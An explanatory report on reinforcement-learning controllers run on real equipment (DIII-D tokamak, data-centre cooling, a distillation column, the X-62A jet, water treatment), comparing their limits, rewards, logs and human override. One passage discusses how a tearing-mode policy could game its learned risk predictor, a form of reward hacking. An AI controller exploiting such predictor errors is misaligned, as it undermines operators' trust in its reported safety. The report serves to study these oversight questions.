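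## What happened when learned controllers ran real equipment?

Learned controllers have run fusion experiments, cooling systems, a distillation column, a fighter jet and a water treatment plant, and the published accounts report mostly success. In nearly every case, the controller worked within limits that people had set, and a conventional system or a pilot could take over. The accounts contain much less about rewards, logs and failures.

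### PACMAN at the DIII-D fusion machine

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas that can be hotter than the core of the sun. The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego runs in pulses of a few seconds, called shots. Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Princeton University built PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) to let several learned models help run the machine together. ECOticias' *En el tokamak DIII-D de San Diego, la IA PACMAN de Princeton* (2026) dates the laboratory's announcement to 2 September 2026.

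Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe a loop with four stages:

1. The input stage collects measurements and checks them for errors.
2. Models estimate what the plasma is doing or predict what it will do next.
3. Controllers turn those estimates into commands.
4. The output stage resolves conflicts between controllers, applies limits and passes the commands on.

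The loop typically takes about 20 milliseconds, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

*AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026) describes five experiments, one of which used RL. In that experiment, the policy set three power levels every 50 milliseconds: one for the particle beams that heat the plasma's centre, one for the beams aimed further out, and one for the microwave heating. The paper calls this "complete control of the heating systems", but hard-coded limits applied to all three levels. The policy did not control the gas supply or the magnets.

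The researchers trained the controller in a physics simulator to keep the plasma's pressure on a target path and to create an internal transport barrier, a layer that slows the escape of heat. One network classified the state of the barrier, and its output determined which of three other networks set the heating.

The published record of shot 204975 shows several of the inputs, which network was selected, the estimated strength and width of the barrier, and the final commands. This is a fairly good operational trace because an investigator could see which network acted and the software's estimate of the plasma's state, though not why that network's power command was so high. The paper states the goals but gives no reward formula, so readers can't check how much pressure error the policy would allow in exchange for a stronger barrier.

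### What PACMAN does when something is wrong

The input stage checks, for example, whether a temperature reading is above zero and whether a measurement is too old. The age check would have caught the frozen water-level reading in the earlier tank example. If an essential input is faulty, the controller issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands, the output stage sends neither and informs the operators. It then keeps every remaining command between a minimum and a maximum, even though many lower-level programs have their own limits.

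Issuing no command may not be a safe state. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest that future versions could start a controlled shutdown instead.

The limits also apply to each command separately. Unlike a barrier filter, a fixed maximum on beam power cannot detect a series of permitted commands that together make the plasma unstable. This may be acceptable on a research machine, where researchers expect some shots to go wrong, but a power station would need stronger protection.

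Researchers choose the targets and limits before a shot, and afterwards they can see which inputs failed and repair them before the next one. The paper compares its layers of software to a control room, where experimenters ask physics operators to run something and the operators may refuse. Similarly, a lower-level program can reject PACMAN's request for beam power. But nobody can review an individual command in 50 milliseconds, so Hale's description of people as in charge of the goals is more accurate than calling them "in the loop".

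Another of the five experiments shows how tight the timing condition is. A learned model, not trained by RL, predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds before it would have appeared. A tearing mode is an instability that breaks and reconnects magnetic field lines, and conventional controllers detect it only after it has started. When the predicted probability rose above 10%, a hand-written rule re-aimed one of DIII-D's six microwave sources to suppress the instability. Above 20%, it re-aimed a second source.

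Re-aiming takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma, so the software had less time than that to calculate the probability, smooth out noise and send the command. No person could have done this in time. This setup is easier to explain than the RL policy because anyone can read the rule, but a neural network still calculates the probability.

PACMAN also makes it easy to change models. Hale quotes Rothstein as saying that the first model took months to install and the second a couple of days, and that the team could retrain a model and install the new one a week later. For a model that detects waves in the plasma, researchers can load new weights between shots of the same experiment. This speeds up research but gives engineers more versions to test and log.

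### Two more policies on the same machine

In *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, Rothstein, Seo and colleagues describe an earlier RL policy that avoided tearing modes by adjusting the beams and the plasma's shape. They trained several versions with different levels of caution. The more cautious ones earned reward for keeping the predicted risk of a tearing mode low, while the others could accept more risk in return for higher pressure. Researchers can therefore set the trade-off between safety and performance explicitly in the reward.

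The predicted risk came from another neural network, which the team had trained on past DIII-D experiments. NEI Magazine quotes a team member comparing this method to practising in a flight simulator. The method makes reward hacking possible, because the policy could find conditions that the predictor wrongly rates as stable. In the experiment, the policy kept the predicted risk below its limit of 0.5, but a policy that exploited the predictor's errors would also have kept it below that limit.

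The magnetic sensors, which provided an independent check, showed no tearing mode in the controlled shot, and the plasma reached a higher pressure than in a stable comparison shot. This is good evidence that the policy did not exploit errors in the predictor in that shot. The researchers had to slow down some of the policy's commanded changes because the machine could not follow them.

Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, tried something harder. A plasma spins at different speeds at different distances from its centre, and they wanted a policy to control the speed at all of them. It set the power and torque of the beams, the microwave power and the gas supply. They published the complete reward:

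$$R(t) = -\lVert \text{rot}_{\text{target}}(t) - \text{rot}(t) \rVert_2^2$$

The reward penalizes the squared difference between the target and actual rotation, summed over 33 positions. It has no term for instability, energy use or wear on the equipment. A policy that overworked a gas valve to match the target would score as well as one that matched it without doing so, so other parts of the control system had to provide protection.

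The team had no accurate simulator, so they used records of about 18,000 shots to train 25 models of the machine. They picked one at random for each practice run so that the policy could not exploit the errors of any single model. They compared 13 learning methods in simulation. PPO had the smallest average error, 29.5, against 36.5 for imitating past experiments. Several methods designed for learning from old data did much worse than imitation.

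On the real machine, the policy took control 1.5 seconds into shot 203022. When the rotation target dropped at 3 seconds, the policy sharply increased the gas supply and slightly reduced the torque, and the rotation fell. But the rotation stayed some distance from its target throughout the shot. Tracking was noticeably better in simulation, where the policy received smooth measurements that analysts had reconstructed after each shot. In the experiment, it received noisier real-time estimates.

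After the target changed again at 4.5 seconds, the plasma's rotation jumped near the centre. The researchers looked for a tearing mode and for another common disturbance but found no clear evidence of either, and they report that the cause is unclear, even though they had a detailed record of commands and measurements. The rotation moved back towards the target at about 5.2 seconds without help from the controller. Some of the beam and microwave equipment also malfunctioned during the session, and the team recommends training future policies to cope with such faults.

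*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) demonstrates that RL policies can also control DIII-D's magnets from raw magnetic measurements, without the usual step of calculating the plasma's shape. Such policies have generally assumed that every sensor works, but PACMAN's input stage does not make that assumption.

### Cooling data centres and other buildings

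In 2016 Google's software recommended settings for data-centre cooling, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 Google gave a newer version direct control. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, explained the design that year in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

Every five minutes, the software took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then chose the combination that would use the least energy within the safety constraints. This method is closer to model-predictive control with a learned model than to the policies at DIII-D. Its objective is also easier to understand than most rewards, because the constraints are separate from the energy saving and the software cannot violate them to save more energy.

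The software rejected actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. It checked the rest against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's local control system checked them again before carrying them out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the cooling then returned smoothly to conventional rules. They have a realistic chance to do this in a five-minute cycle, but not in a 50-millisecond one.

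DeepMind reported that savings grew from about 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months, as the software learned from more data. Tests at launch do not cover later versions of a controller that keeps learning. DeepMind also kept the software within a narrow operating range, giving up some possible savings for reliability.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested RL at two commercial sites with the building-equipment company Trane and measured energy savings of about 9% and 13% (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). These savings are much smaller than the 30% at Google's data centres, but the buildings and their existing controls were different, so the gap does not show that either result is wrong.

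The researchers list evaluation among their main difficulties. A building never has exactly the same weather and occupants twice, so nobody can directly observe how much energy the old controls would have used on the same day. The researchers also had trouble learning from past data and satisfying all the constraints. An engineer copying the system would probably learn more from these difficulties than from the percentages.

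### A distillation column in Japan

In January and February 2022, an RL policy from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa ran a distillation column for 35 consecutive days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Conventional automatic control had not worked for this part of the process, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand.

The policy had to maintain product quality, keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa's announcement of the trial lists these goals but gives no reward formula, so it is unclear how much quality the policy would have given up to save steam, which a safety assessor would want to know.

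In March 2023, Yokogawa announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted the controller after about a year of use, and reported 40% lower steam consumption than under manual control. The adoption is stronger evidence that the controller works than the percentage is, because a plant owner has little reason to keep a controller that spoils its product. Part of the saving may come from automating a manual task rather than from RL, and a comparison with manual control cannot separate the two.

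The long run is still weak evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a dangerous failure is compatible with a rate as high as one every 280 hours. A full year without one would lower that to about one every 2,900 hours. Both figures are far short of the 100,000 hours between dangerous failures that engineers can claim for an ordinary control system under IEC 61508. The column's safety therefore has to depend on protection outside the policy.

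### A fighter jet with safety pilots aboard

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew the Guardrails tests, first flew under the control of AI agents in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within about 2,000 feet of it. The US defence research agency DARPA announced in April 2024 that the X-62A team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

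The agents used machine learning, including RL, and flew the aircraft themselves. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. DARPA did not reveal who won, and its announcement did not include the reward function.

It is encouraging that the switch went unused, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if no pilot had intervened in any flight, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 13%. The pilots were also specialists who were expecting trouble, so their performance is weak evidence of how a bored operator would respond after months of routine service.

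The programme has continued to fly with people on board. In May 2024, US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during an AI-controlled flight, again with a safety pilot. After the Guardrails flights that September, the aircraft had been used to test both human override of a learned controller and automatic override of a human.

### Water treatment

RLCore, whose software runs at the Drayton Valley plant, agrees with operators on hard limits, which can cover chemical concentrations, pump speeds and stress on the equipment, according to Amii. Revan MacQueen, an engineer at the company, told Amii that operators are "always in control" of the plant and will remain necessary because plants run into situations the software cannot handle by itself.

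MacQueen also reported efficiency gains of 10–20% in some projects, worth thousands in materials and energy each year. RLCore has a commercial interest in favourable figures, and the article does not identify the projects or the method of comparison, or describe the reward or the logs. The company has moved beyond a single trial, and since June 2026 it has sold a version that keeps learning in service. The missing information about versions and logs therefore matters more, because the hard limits protect against a bad dose but do not show which version of the policy set it.

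### The cases compared

| Case | What it could change | Who or what could stop or limit it | Published records or explanations | Published reward | Run and reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN's RL policy | Beam and microwave heating | Input checks and command limits; people set goals between shots | Inputs, selected network and commands | Goals only | One shot shown; controlled pressure and barriers |
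| Tearing-mode policy | Beam power and plasma shape | Limits on how fast settings changed | Predicted risk and magnetic signals | Principle, with several levels of caution | One shot shown; no tearing mode |
| Rotation policy | Beams, microwaves and gas | DIII-D's control system | Rotation and commands; one jump unexplained | Full formula | About four seconds; followed targets with a steady error |
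| Google data centres | Cooling settings | Operators, two layers of checks, conventional fallback | Description of the safety design | Energy use, with separate constraints | Nine months in the 2018 account; about 30% savings |
| Commercial buildings | Cooling settings | Constraints on the controller | Technical account of difficulties | Energy use, with constraints | Trials at two sites; 9% and 13% savings |
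| Distillation column | Valves | Plant operators | Summary of results | Goals only | 35 days, then adopted after about a year; 40% less steam |
| X-62A | The aircraft's flight | Safety pilots | Summary of flights | None | 21 flights; safety switch unused in dogfights |
| RLCore | Chemical doses and filter washing | Operators and hard limits | None in Amii's account | None | In commercial use; 10–20% gains in some projects |

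The most common safeguard is a set of limits outside the policy, which people choose and the policy cannot change. Most of the slower systems could also fall back on a conventional controller or experienced operators. Engineers probably adopted these measures first because they work whether or not anyone understands the policy. Human override in the sense of Article 14 is realistic for the cooling systems, the column and the water plant, and was available on the X-62A. At DIII-D, it consists mainly of decisions made before the shot.

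Reward alignment has the weakest record. Only the rotation policy came with a complete reward formula, and that formula left out safety. The record on explanations is little better. Some of the DIII-D papers include enough data to reconstruct what a controller did, but none of these accounts describes an operator using an explanation of a particular action to decide whether to intervene.

None of the accounts records how often a person or an automatic limit overrode the controller, which is probably the most useful number missing from them. If PACMAN's output stage had to restrain the heating policy on every cycle, the shot might look the same to a reader as one in which the policy behaved perfectly. For the cooling systems, a count of manual exits and the operators' reasons for them would show whether operators trusted the software and whether they were right.

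The documented problems are mild: a steady tracking error, an unexplained jump, broken heating equipment, and the factory heating controller's disappointing results in operation. Research papers reported all of them. Company announcements rarely mention comparable problems, although commercial plants probably had some.

Company accounts are fairly reliable evidence that a controller ran and that its owner was satisfied enough to keep using it. They are less reliable about the size of the benefit, which depends on whether the controller is compared with manual control, past performance or a well-tuned conventional controller. A buyer should ask for the raw measurements and for a trial that alternates between the old and new controllers under similar conditions.

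Successful cases are also more likely to be reported. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes its experiments as "some of the successful applications" of PACMAN, and a company that abandons a trial after two weeks has little reason to announce it. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases because the number of failed shots and abandoned trials is unknown.
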